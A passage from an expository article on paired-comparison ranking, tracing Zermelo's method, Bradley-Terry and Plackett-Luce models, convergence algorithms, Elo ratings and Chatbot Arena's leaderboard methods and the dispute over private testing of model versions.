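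In a complete, irreducible round robin, the points already give the order of strength, as the previous section showed, so the calculation was not needed to find it. Zermelo extended this result to reducible tournaments. If a lower group of p players never beat anyone above it, each of its members won at most k(p − 1) games, where k is the number of games per pair, while everyone above the group won at least kp games against it. The order by points is therefore always compatible with the order by strength. Bühlmann and Huber later proved that, among models based on differences in scores, only Zermelo's ranks players by their points.

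The strengths do change the distances. Lasker has 3.2 times as many points as the last player but almost eleven times his strength. To see why, divide equation (8) by u_i for a complete round robin:

g_i / u_i = k · Σ_j 1 / (u_i + u_j).

The sum is larger for a weaker player because his denominators are smaller. He has more points per unit of strength than a stronger player, so the ratio of their strengths is further from 1 than the ratio of their points. With only two players, the sums are equal and the ratio of strengths equals the ratio of points. Zermelo had complained that point totals overrate mediocre players, and this method was his answer.

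Unlike points alone, the strengths also give forecasts. Lasker should score 59 per cent against the runner-up and 92 per cent against the player in last place. These forecasts are based on no evidence beyond the points, since in a complete round robin the point totals determine all the strengths. They also come without margins of error. If each game counts as one independent trial, the difference between the top two players' log-strengths is only 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.7, so twenty games each are too few to establish that Lasker was stronger than the runner-up.

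*Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) reports that modern software gives the same results, and that a model that also predicts draws changes them little. The note describes Zermelo's technique as arduous and criticizes him for not pointing out that the ratio of two strengths is the odds of winning, or that their logarithms form a linear scale. Zermelo seems to have stopped his calculation slightly early. His printed figures give Lasker an expected total of 15.9 points, not 16. Another iteration would have raised Lasker's strength to about 26.6, and full convergence to about 27.

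Lasker, who ranked first in Zermelo's table, wrote a letter in 1929 expressing appreciation for the paper. Glickman calls the tournament arguably the last great performance of Lasker's career.

### Slow convergence

Bradley and Terry described the same iteration in 1952. In 1956, Dykstra showed that it can converge slowly, particularly from poor starting values, and examined ways to choose better ones.

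A simple case shows the cause. Suppose a player has won 19 of 20 games against opponents whose strengths are all fixed at 1. His own strength should be 19, since 19/(19 + 1) is 95 per cent. Zermelo's rule becomes

new u = 19(u + 1)/20,

which takes a starting value of 1 to 1.9, then to 2.76, and only to 8.2 after ten rounds. Each round removes 5 per cent of the remaining error. In general the rule removes the fraction of games that the player lost, so it is slowest for players who win nearly everything. It also makes Zermelo's stopping rule risky. If the last round changed this player's strength by 0.01, it still has 0.19 to go.

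### Hunter's lower bound

Zermelo's proof compares guesses with a solution and does not use the likelihood. A later explanation treats each round as a step that increases the likelihood. In *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, Hunter (2004) built on earlier work with Lange and Yang and classed the iteration as a *minorisation-maximisation* algorithm. Such an algorithm replaces a function that is hard to maximize with a simpler one that lies below it and touches it at the current guess. It then maximizes the simpler function and repeats.

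The awkward terms in the log-likelihood are the −ln(u_i + u_j), which tie the strengths together. The curve −ln x bends upwards, so it lies above each of its tangent lines:

−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y, with equality only at x = y.

Let s_ij be the current value of u_i + u_j, and use it as y. At equal strengths of 1, for example, s_ij is 2. If the sum rises to 3, the tangent gives −1.19, which is below the true −1.10. Replacing every awkward term by its tangent leaves, apart from constants, a separate expression for each player:

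g_i · ln u_i − u_i · Σ_j k_ij / s_ij.

This is largest at u_i = g_i ÷ [Σ_j k_ij / s_ij], which is Zermelo's rule. The new strengths therefore raise the lower function or leave it unchanged. The log-likelihood equals the lower function at the old strengths and is at least as high as that function at the new ones, so the log-likelihood cannot fall. The last column of the A, B, C table shows it rising.

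Hunter shows that the iteration cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. When the log-likelihood is written in terms of scores, it is concave, meaning it never bends upwards, so it has no lower local maxima. In an irreducible tournament it has exactly one maximum once the scale is fixed, and the iteration converges to it from any positive starting point.

The lower bound also yields algorithms for models with home advantage, with ties, or with rankings of more than two competitors. Hunter tested the algorithm for rankings on the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, after removing four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered, which left 83. He compared it with Newton's method, which approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic surface and moves to the peak of that surface. Newton's method did not work reliably until Hunter used a minorisation-maximisation step whenever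 a Newton step failed to raise the likelihood.

With this safeguard, Newton's method needed 10 rounds and Hunter's algorithm needed 26. But Newton's method used 14.45 million arithmetic operations and Hunter's algorithm 0.22 million, because each Newton round inverts an 82-by-82 matrix. Hunter found 26 rounds surprisingly few, since such algorithms often need several hundred. Newton's method is usually fastest when there are few competitors.

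### Newman's rule

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a faster rule by grouping the terms of the same equation differently. Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. The rule is

new u_i = [Σ_j w_ij · u_j / (u_i + u_j)] ÷ [Σ_j w_ji / (u_i + u_j)].

If we again multiply the top and bottom by the old u_i, the new strength is the old strength multiplied by a ratio of two sums. The top sum adds up player i's chances of having lost the games he won, and the bottom sum adds up his chances of having won the games he lost. His strength therefore rises if his wins were, in total, more surprising than his losses. For the player with 19 wins in 20 games against equal opponents, the rule gives 19 ÷ 1 = 19 in a single step.

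In the A, B, C tournament, updating all three strengths simultaneously from 1 : 1 : 1 gives the exact answer, 2 : 1 : ½, in one step. This example is unusually easy because A and C have one opponent each and B won as many games as he lost. For Zermelo's three players with ½, 1 and 1½ points, the first simultaneous update gives 1 : 3 : 9, while the solution is about 1 : 2.1 : 4.5.

Simultaneous updates can also fail to converge. If A and B are the only players and A beats B 2–1, the ratio of their strengths alternates forever between 1:1 and 4:1 and never reaches 2:1. Newman updates one player at a time, using the latest strengths of the others, and proves that the likelihood then rises until it reaches its maximum. With this method, the two-player example takes one round and the A, B, C example takes two.

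Newman compared the two rules, updating one player at a time in both. He counted the rounds each rule needed before every player's chance of beating an average opponent was within one millionth of its final value. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Competitors | Comparisons | Rounds, Zermelo | Rounds, Newman | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated games | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 | 104 times |
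| Dominance among captive wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 | 17 times |
| American football plays | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 | 3.4 times |
| Photographs judged by age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 | 41 times |

For the photographs, the running time fell from more than eight minutes to 11 seconds. The hundredfold gain comes from simulated data that follow the model exactly. On real data without ties, the gains ranged from 3.4 to 41 times. They ranged from 3.3 to 22 times when Newman added a prior equivalent to one extra win and one extra loss for each player against an average opponent. Those extra games also make every tournament irreducible.

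Newman's rule was faster in every comparison he reports, but he has not proved that it always is. He found a family of rules ranging from Zermelo's to his own, and proved that some of them converge faster than Zermelo's. The proof does not cover the rule he recommends.

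## Rediscovery by Bradley and Terry, and the arguments for the formula

Glickman describes the study of paired comparisons as mostly dormant after Zermelo's 1929 paper, until several papers revived it in 1951 and 1952. The first of them dealt with Thurstone's model rather than Zermelo's.

### Mosteller on Thurstone's model

The statistician Frederick Mosteller worked on the problem at Harvard under a grant from the RAND Corporation. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's law, needs weaker assumptions than Thurstone had made. Thurstone assumed that the impressions of different items are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that every pair has the same correlation r, and every item the same spread d. Thurstone's law then becomes

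S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · d√(2 − 2r).

The factor after x₁₂ is the same for every pair, so it only changes the unit of the scale. That unit is arbitrary, so the experimenter can calculate as before.

Mosteller also justified the usual way of calculating scores. Observed values of x rarely agree exactly. If x₁₂ = 0.5, x₂₃ = 0.4 and x₁₃ = 0.6, for example, the first two values put items 1 and 3 0.9 apart, but the third puts them 0.6 apart. Experimenters scored each item by averaging its x values against all items, counting its value against itself as zero. In the example, the scores are 0.37, −0.03 and −0.33, and their differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, each 0.1 away from the observed value. Mosteller proved that this procedure gives the least-squares solution, meaning that no other scores have a smaller sum of squared errors. Averaging does not remove the infinite values of x that arise in chess tables.

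### Taste tests in Virginia

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry came to paired comparisons through food research. Bradley worked at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, where researchers needed to answer questions such as whether an insecticide or a type of packaging affected a product's taste. Tasters usually gave numerical scores. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) listed several reasons to distrust these scores. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only part of it, and their average scores differ. He quoted two food researchers who compared such a scale to a rubber yardstick, because the gap between two samples often shrinks when a better third sample is added. A taster who only picks the better of two samples needs no scale, and tires less than one who has to try many.

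A choice does not record how much better the preferred sample was. In his survey *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) wrote that this loss would make paired comparisons about 64 per cent as efficient as numerical scores if the scores met the usual statistical assumptions. An experimenter would then need about 57 per cent more judgments for the same precision. But Bradley had argued in 1953 that when samples hardly differ, numerical scores may only look more precise.

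Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. With only two items, the chances of choosing each add up to 1 and can serve as measures of the items' worth. For larger experiments, Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive number as its strength and assumed that the chances in each comparison are in proportion to the two strengths. Bradley later called this a heuristic extension of the two-item case. Like Zermelo, Bradley and Terry did not derive the formula from more basic assumptions. They made the strengths add up to 1 and estimated them by maximum likelihood, as Zermelo had done.

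In their small example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled wins | Pooled strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 7 | 0.532 | 8 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.474 | 5 | 0.299 | 12 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.474 | 3 | 0.168 | 10 | 0.325 |

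Bradley and Terry's main test checks whether the items differ at all by comparing the highest likelihood the model can reach with the likelihood when all strengths are equal. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of these likelihoods. For the pooled judgments it is about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than half the time, so the diets seem equally good.

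Fitting separate strengths for each judge raises the statistic by 8.5. If the judges had the same tastes, an increase this large would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time. (These percentages are rough, since they rely on a large-sample approximation.) The pooled strengths describe neither judge, because the two seem to have disagreed, mainly about diet 1, which Judge 1 liked least and Judge 2 liked most.

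Bradley and Terry also advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes. Equal differences between logarithms always mean equal odds. In Judge 2's results, for example, the model gives diet 1 a 64 per cent chance of beating diet 2, and diet 2 the same chance of beating diet 3. The logarithm falls by 0.576 both times, but the strength falls by 0.233 and then by only 0.131, which makes the first gap look larger.

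In 1954 Bradley added a test of whether the formula fits the data. Four items form six pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only three free strengths, so it may fit the data poorly. In his survey, Bradley applies the test to a taste test of four versions of a product, published by Dykstra in 1960, in which versions 3 and 4 were never compared with each other. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

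| Comparison | Number of judgments | Times tasters chose the first | Number the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 against 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 against 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 against 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

Even if the model were exactly right, discrepancies at least this large would appear in more than a third of such experiments. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience of food and consumer testing. But this is not much evidence for Zermelo's formula over Thurstone's, since the two give very similar results. Bradley cites a 1958 comparison of typewriter carbon papers as an example.

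### Ford's condition

The mathematician Lester Ford proposed the same model in 1957 and asked when the strengths have a unique maximum-likelihood estimate. His condition, as Hamilton and colleagues quote it, is that for every division of the items into two groups, some item in the second group has been preferred at least once to some item in the first. Because this must also hold with the groups swapped, each group must contain an item that has been preferred at least once to an item in the other, which is Zermelo's irreducibility condition.

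Ford also proved that the iteration converges and that in a complete round robin the strengths rank the players in the same order as their wins. Zermelo had proved both results. Ford did not discuss reducible tournaments, for which Zermelo had worked out a complete theory.

Bradley rediscovered a simple case of that theory. In a modified version of the taste test above, he supposed that tasters always preferred versions 2 and 3 to versions 1 and 4. He estimated strengths within each pair from the comparisons between its two members, getting 0.73 and 0.27 for the upper pair and 0.40 and 0.60 for the lower. He then multiplied the lower pair's strengths by an infinitely small number. These pairs are two of Zermelo's prime tournaments. Bradley thought such cases were unusual in practice, which may be why he did not develop the idea further.

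### Who knew of Zermelo's paper

Bradley, Terry and Ford did not cite Zermelo. Ford does not seem to have known Bradley and Terry's paper. The earliest citation of Zermelo that Glickman found in the literature on paired comparisons is in a 1955 article on rating chess players by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good mentioned Zermelo only to note that their models shared a property. Hammond, Johnson and Miller (2014), in *The James Function*, also believe Good was the first to draw attention to Zermelo's paper.

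David and Edwards say instead that John Moon and Leo Moser, mathematicians at the University of Alberta, brought Zermelo's paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. Both accounts can be true if few statisticians noticed Good's brief remark. Even in 1982, Bradley wrote that Zermelo was apparently the first to propose the model but credited Ford with proving that the iteration converges, although Zermelo had published a proof 28 years before Ford.

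The evidence points to repeated discovery rather than influence. Ford would have had little reason to prove Zermelo's theorems again if he had known them, and Bradley could have used Zermelo's treatment of reducible tournaments. The missing citations alone would not settle the question, since an author may have seen a paper without citing it. Glickman calls today's chess players indirect inheritors of Zermelo's work because the official rating system that Arpad Elo devised rests on the same formula, but he also notes that Elo did not cite Zermelo. It is better to say that Elo's system and Zermelo's paper share a formula than that one descends from the other.

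### Why so many people chose this formula

Hamilton and colleagues argue for the formula on grounds of simplicity. Suppose we want to calculate a probability from two positive strengths, u_i and u_j. The probability should be one half when the strengths are equal, and it should approach 0 or 1 when one strength becomes very small or very large compared with the other. The formula u_i / (u_i + u_j) meets these requirements with one addition and one division, and no other formula with two or fewer arithmetic operations meets them.

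This may explain why Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all arrived at the formula, but it doesn't show that chess players or tasters behave as the formula predicts. Several authors between 1955 and 1967 tried to derive the formula from assumptions about behaviour.

### Good's transitivity of odds

Good assumed that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, then A beats C at odds of 4 to 1. In general, with p_ij for the probability that i beats j,

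(p_ij / p_ji) · (p_jk / p_kj) = p_ik / p_ki.

To derive the formula, let r be any reference player and let u_i be the odds that i beats r. The odds that r beats j are then 1/u_j, so the odds that i beats j are u_i/u_j, and i wins with probability u_i / (u_i + u_j).

Another way of stating the assumption is that the two possible cycles among three players are equally likely. In the example, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 2/3 · 2/3 · 1/5 = 4/45. The probability of the reverse cycle is 1/3 · 1/3 · 4/5, which is also 4/45.

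Good's derivation requires every pair to have a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. Its weakest premise is that the odds multiply exactly. Intuition supports only the less precise condition that if B has a better chance against C than against D, then A should too. Thurstone's Case V also satisfies this condition, but in the example it gives A an 80.6 per cent chance of beating C, while Good's rule gives 80 per cent. If the odds are 9 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, Case V gives A a 99.5 per cent chance of beating C and Good's rule gives 98.8 per cent.

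Thomas Jech defended the multiplication rule in 1983 by imagining that A and C can be compared only through their games against B. He counted a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, counted a win for C if both results go the other way, and ignored all other combinations. The odds then multiply by construction. Jech concluded that there is only one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues consider a little bold. When A and C play each other, the result does not depend on B, and A's style may suit him better against C than against B.

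The baseball writer Bill James hoped to derive the formula from weaker conditions. In 1981 he conjectured that only one formula for a team's chance of beating another, given their winning percentages, meets six seemingly obvious conditions. For example, equal teams should have equal chances, and a team that wins 60 per cent of its games should have a 60 per cent chance against an average team. Hammond and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing other functions that meet all six conditions. When a team that wins one third of its games plays one that wins a quarter, Zermelo's formula gives the first team a 60 per cent chance, while one of these alternatives gives it 62.5 per cent. Deriving the formula therefore requires an assumption as specific as Good's.

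### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce considered choices among any number of options. Under his choice axiom, published in 1959, removing some options does not change the relative chances of the rest. Suppose half the customers in a café order coffee, 30 per cent tea and 20 per cent juice. If the café runs out of juice, coffee's share should rise to 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, and tea's to 37.5 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

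If T is the full set of options and S is a smaller set taken from it, the axiom is

P(i from S) = P(i from T) ÷ [the sum of P(k from T) over all k in S].

We can define each option's strength as its probability of being chosen from the full set. The probability of choosing option i from any smaller set that contains it is then its strength, u_i, divided by the total strength of the options in that set. For two options i and j, this is u_i / (u_i + u_j).

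Luce defended the axiom by supposing that people narrow down their options before making a final choice. The probability of choosing coffee from a menu is then the probability of narrowing the menu to hot drinks, multiplied by the probability of choosing coffee from the hot drinks. He argued that for simple decisions this product should not depend on the intermediate set, but acknowledged that in complex decisions the way people group the options probably does affect the result.

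The weakest premise is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. This cannot be tested with paired comparisons alone, because the judge never sees a third option. Paired comparisons can only show whether the odds for different pairs multiply as Good required.

### Bühlmann and Huber on win totals

Under Zermelo's model, the win totals are *sufficient*, meaning that they contain all the information in the results about the players' strengths. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved a converse in 1963. As Hamilton and colleagues present it, if games are independent given the players' strengths and the win totals are sufficient, then the formula must be Zermelo's. Glickman instead describes the theorem as a result about rankings.

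The proof uses a cycle. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every player with the same number of wins. If only the totals matter, the reversed results must have the same probability, so

p_AB · p_BC · p_CA = p_BA · p_CB · p_AC.

This is the equal-cycles version of Good's assumption, which leads to the formula. Under Thurstone's Case V, the two cycles in the example have probabilities of 8.6 and 9.0 per cent, so the win totals leave out a little information.

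The weak point is the assumption that the totals are sufficient. It makes calculation easier, but nothing about chess or taste suggests that it is true. For any given schedule, it excludes the extra credit that Gelbfuhs gave for beating strong opponents. The result also doesn't independently support Good's assumption, because both arguments rely on the same relation between odds. Hamilton and colleagues remark that several of these derivations are almost restatements of one idea.

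### The largest of many impressions

The formula also follows from Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions, if one replaces the normal distribution. In the simplest case, an item of strength 3 makes three impressions on a judge and an item of strength 1 makes one, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The judge chooses the item that made the largest impression. Each of the four impressions is equally likely to be the largest, so the first item wins three times out of four.

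This works for any continuous distribution. If G(x) is the probability that one impression is below x, the probability that all of u impressions are below x is G(x) raised to the power u. The formula still holds when u is not a whole number. Erich Lehmann introduced this family of distributions in 1953 for a different purpose, and Bradley connected it with paired comparisons in 1965.

W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh gave the idea a psychological interpretation in 1967. They treated a sensation as the combined result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of them, its distribution approaches one of three *extreme-value distributions*, and all three lead to Zermelo's formula. The best known is the Gumbel distribution, which arises, for example, when the stimuli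 are normally distributed.

With a suitable unit of measurement, item i's impression is below x with probability

exp(−u_i · e^(−x)).

Writing s_i for the score ln u_i turns this into exp(−e^(−(x − s_i))). A higher score therefore moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The probability that i beats j then follows in three steps:

1. The density of i's impression at x is the derivative of this probability, u_i · e^(−x) · exp(−u_i · e^(−x)).
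2. If i's impression equals x, item i wins when j's impression is below x. This has probability exp(−u_j · e^(−x)).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of x gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ u_i · e^(−x) · exp(−(u_i + u_j) · e^(−x)) dx.

Replacing the first factor, u_i, with u_i + u_j turns the integrand into the density of a Gumbel impression of strength u_i + u_j, which integrates to 1. The original integral is therefore u_i / (u_i + u_j), or σ(s_i − s_j) in terms of scores.

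The derivation assumes that impressions are independent and that they all have a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. The Gumbel distribution is hard to justify because nobody observes the impressions. It is not obvious why a taster should respond to the largest stimulus rather than the average one, and the two rules predict choices too similar for data to show which is right. But independence is the weakest assumption when the items being compared are similar, as the last part of this section shows.

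### Choices among several items and full rankings

The Gumbel argument extends to more than two items. All of i's rivals have impressions below x with probability exp(−S · e^(−x)), where S is the sum of their strengths, so S replaces u_j. The probability of choosing i is then its strength divided by the total strength of all the items, as in Luce's axiom.

A full ranking can be treated as a series of such choices. The judge first chooses the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three items,

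P(i first, j second, k third) = u_i / (u_i + u_j + u_k) · u_j / (u_j + u_k).

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. Bradley and Terry had already proposed the formula for three items in a 1952 report of the Virginia station.

In 1960 Pendergrass and Bradley proposed another extension, which gives each ranking a probability proportional to u_i² · u_j. This is equivalent to comparing all three pairs and starting again whenever the results form a cycle. The table shows both models for A, B and C with strengths 4 : 2 : 1.

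| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Pendergrass and Bradley |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.432 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.027 |

In the Plackett-Luce column, the three rankings that place A above B have a total probability of 0.667, which equals A's chance of beating B in a paired comparison. In the column for Pendergrass and Bradley's model the total is 0.703, so the presence of C affects how often A finishes ahead of B. That model does have a convenient sufficient statistic, the sum of each item's ranks. Bradley reports that in 1961 it fitted data from taste experiments well and gave estimates that agreed with those from paired comparisons.

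The Plackett-Luce model also depends on the judge picking the best item first. If he picked the worst item first, with probability proportional to 1/u, the probabilities of A, C, B and B, A, C would swap. With two items, the probabilities are the same whether he picks the better or the worse.

A model can match Zermelo's formula for every pair and still disagree with Luce's axiom for three items. Hamilton and colleagues describe one in which each item's impression follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the item's strength. With strengths of 2, 1 and 1, the first item wins two thirds of its comparisons against either of the others, as in Zermelo's model. But its impression is the largest of the three with probability 8/15, or about 0.533, while Luce's axiom gives 0.5. Good agreement with paired comparisons is therefore not enough to justify using the Plackett-Luce model for rankings.

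### Near-duplicate options

The standard objection to Luce's axiom concerns a commuter who is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. A blue bus is then added, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. Each pair of options has even odds, so all three have the same strength, and the axiom gives each a probability of one third. Adding the blue bus therefore reduces the car's share from a half to a third. We would instead expect the car to keep its half and the buses to get a quarter each. But that would change the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which would violate the axiom.

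The problem with the Gumbel derivation is that it assumes independence. The model draws the commuter's impression of each bus separately, so the buses have two chances to beat the car. They have only one chance if he has the same impression of both.

Equal strengths still describe the three paired comparisons perfectly, so this form of the objection applies to choices among several options but not to Zermelo's formula. But the formula does fail if one bus is slightly better. If the blue bus is a little cheaper, for example, the commuter almost always prefers it to the red bus, but the small saving barely affects his choice between bus and car. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 comparisons of each pair, and the probabilities that Zermelo's model gives when fitted to all three pairs.

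| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bus preferred to red bus | 99% | 82% |
| Blue bus preferred to car | 53% | 70% |
| Car preferred to red bus | 50% | 67% |

If odds multiplied, the last two observed figures would imply that the commuter prefers the blue bus to the red one only 53 per cent of the time. The fitted strengths are a compromise, and the probabilities they give are wrong by about 17 percentage points for every pair. They place the car well below one bus and well above the other, although the commuter is almost indifferent between the car and either bus.

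Bradley's test of fit would easily detect this. Its statistic is about 45, and if the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 4 only about 5 per cent of the time. In his experience, when the model failed, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and that characteristic may have influenced judgments whenever those items were compared.

Thurstone's general law can describe this example because it allows correlated impressions. Suppose every impression has a spread of 1, the car and the red bus are at the same point on the scale, and the blue bus is 0.1 higher. If the commuter's impression of the car is uncorrelated with his impressions of the buses, he prefers the blue bus to the car 53 per cent of the time. If his impressions of the two buses have a correlation of 0.999, he prefers the blue bus to the red one 99 per cent of the time. Mosteller's simplification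 does not apply, since it requires the same correlation for every pair. Allowing each pair its own correlation brings back Thurstone's original problem of more unknowns than equations.

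## From a table of players to a learned scoring function

Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, started from a finished table of results and gave every item in it a separate strength. A chess federation would have to repeat that calculation after every event, but it can avoid this by updating the ratings after each game. The designers of a search engine need to rank pages that mostly nobody has compared, which they can do by calculating each page's score from its features.

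### Elo ratings

The American chess federation introduced Arpad Elo's rating system in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation adopted it about ten years later. After each game, a player's rating R changes according to the rule

new R = R + K · (S − E).

S is the player's result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result the ratings predict, and K determines how far a single game can move a rating.

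Elo originally calculated E from the normal curve. He assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two performances has a standard deviation of 200·√2, or about 283 points. This is Thurstone's Case V with a different unit. The American federation later switched to the logistic curve. If the opponent's rating is R′, the expected result is then

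E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − R′)/400)).

Glickman's remark that Elo's system is based on Zermelo's model therefore fits only the later version. The two versions agree closely for ordinary pairings, so a player rated 200 points above his opponent should score 76 per cent under either. They differ more in very uneven games. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker player should score about one point in 101 games under the logistic curve and one in 430 under the normal curve.

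Zermelo's strengths convert to Elo points through R = 400 · log₁₀ u, plus any constant. The formula for E then becomes u / (u + u′). Doubling a player's strength adds 400 · log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 400. Zermelo's figures for New York 1924 put Lasker about 63 points above the runner-up and 414 above last place.

When Elo's rule uses the logistic curve, each update is also one step of gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. Let s and s′ be the two players' scores, the natural logarithms of their strengths.

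1. The first player wins with probability p = σ(s − s′), so the game contributes S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood.
2. The derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p).
3. The derivative of the game's contribution is therefore S(1 − p) − (1 − S)p, which simplifies to S − p.

A step of size η adds η(S − p) to the player's score. One unit of score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, so K is about 174η. The opponent's derivative is the negative of the player's, so the opponent loses the points that the player gains. Under the normal curve, the derivative has an additional factor, which is about one and a half times as large for players 566 points apart as for equal players. Elo's original rule used the normal curve without this factor, so it was not exactly a gradient step.

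Suppose that K is 30 and one player is twice as strong as the other. If their ratings are correct, the stronger player gains 10 points for a win and loses 20 for a defeat. He wins two games out of three, so his rating stays the same on average, though it still changes after every game.

The order of the games also matters. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, A wins ten games in a row, and B wins the next ten. B finishes about 120 points ahead, a gap that implies he is twice as strong, although each has won ten games. A maximum-likelihood fit to all twenty games would rate them equal. For chess players, Elo's ratings may be better, since B may have improved. A smaller K would reduce the effect of order, but ratings would take longer to reflect real improvement.

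### Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena uses paired comparisons to rank language models. A visitor enters a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. At its launch, the site ranked the models by Elo rating (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues 2023, *Chatbot Arena*). The blogger bryanyzhu (2024) explains in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* that the site's code set K to 4, so a vote between equally rated models moved each rating by only two points. Even so, bryanyzhu notes that processing the same votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

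The organisers first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the resulting ratings. In December 2023 they switched to a Bradley-Terry fit of all the votes, by then more than 130,000 on over 40 models. LMSYS (2023), the research group behind the site, explained in an update also titled *Chatbot Arena* that most language models are static and that it had the complete record of votes. Elo's rule is better suited to players who change and organisers who want to update ratings without recalculating everything. The new ratings were very similar to the averages from shuffling. The main improvement was to the margins of error, which had been too wide and now better reflected how many votes each model had.

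The assumption that models stay the same can be false, because companies can change a model without announcing it. LMSYS therefore began to rate different versions separately. It rated GPT-4's March 2023 version at 1201 and its June version at 1152, which implies that the older version had a 57 per cent chance of beating the newer one. Visitors may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also suggested that the voters or their questions might have changed between the two periods.

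Arena, the company that runs the site and was formerly called LMArena, still fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. LMArena's published code weights the votes to correct for some models appearing more often than others, and calculates margins of error from a formula instead of by resampling. Arena also reports a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own.

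### Which votes reach the leaderboard

The most prominent criticism of Chatbot Arena concerns its data. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Luck affects every estimated rating, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if the versions are identical.

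To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is within statistical noise. That is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose to publish only the higher rating benefits from the noise.

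The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for luck alone. If 50 identical models each play 3,000 games without draws against equally strong opponents, the luckiest will be overrated by about 14 points on average.

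New votes gradually remove this error. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allow private testing of several versions. They label a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after its release. Picking the version that Arena's visitors like best still gives an advantage. LMArena considers this a legitimate way to find a better model, while Singh and colleagues worry that companies will tailor their models to the site.

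Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena runs the site, and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

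Even honest votes may not separate the leading models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing the few most influential votes can change the order at the top. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which Elo's results depended heavily on its settings, the Bradley-Terry fit was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and Glickman's Glicko was the most consistent. Zermelo designed his method for unequal numbers of games, so the imbalance alone is not a flaw. But a new model with few comparisons can easily get a rating that is much too high, and a ranking without margins of error hides this.

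### Scores from features

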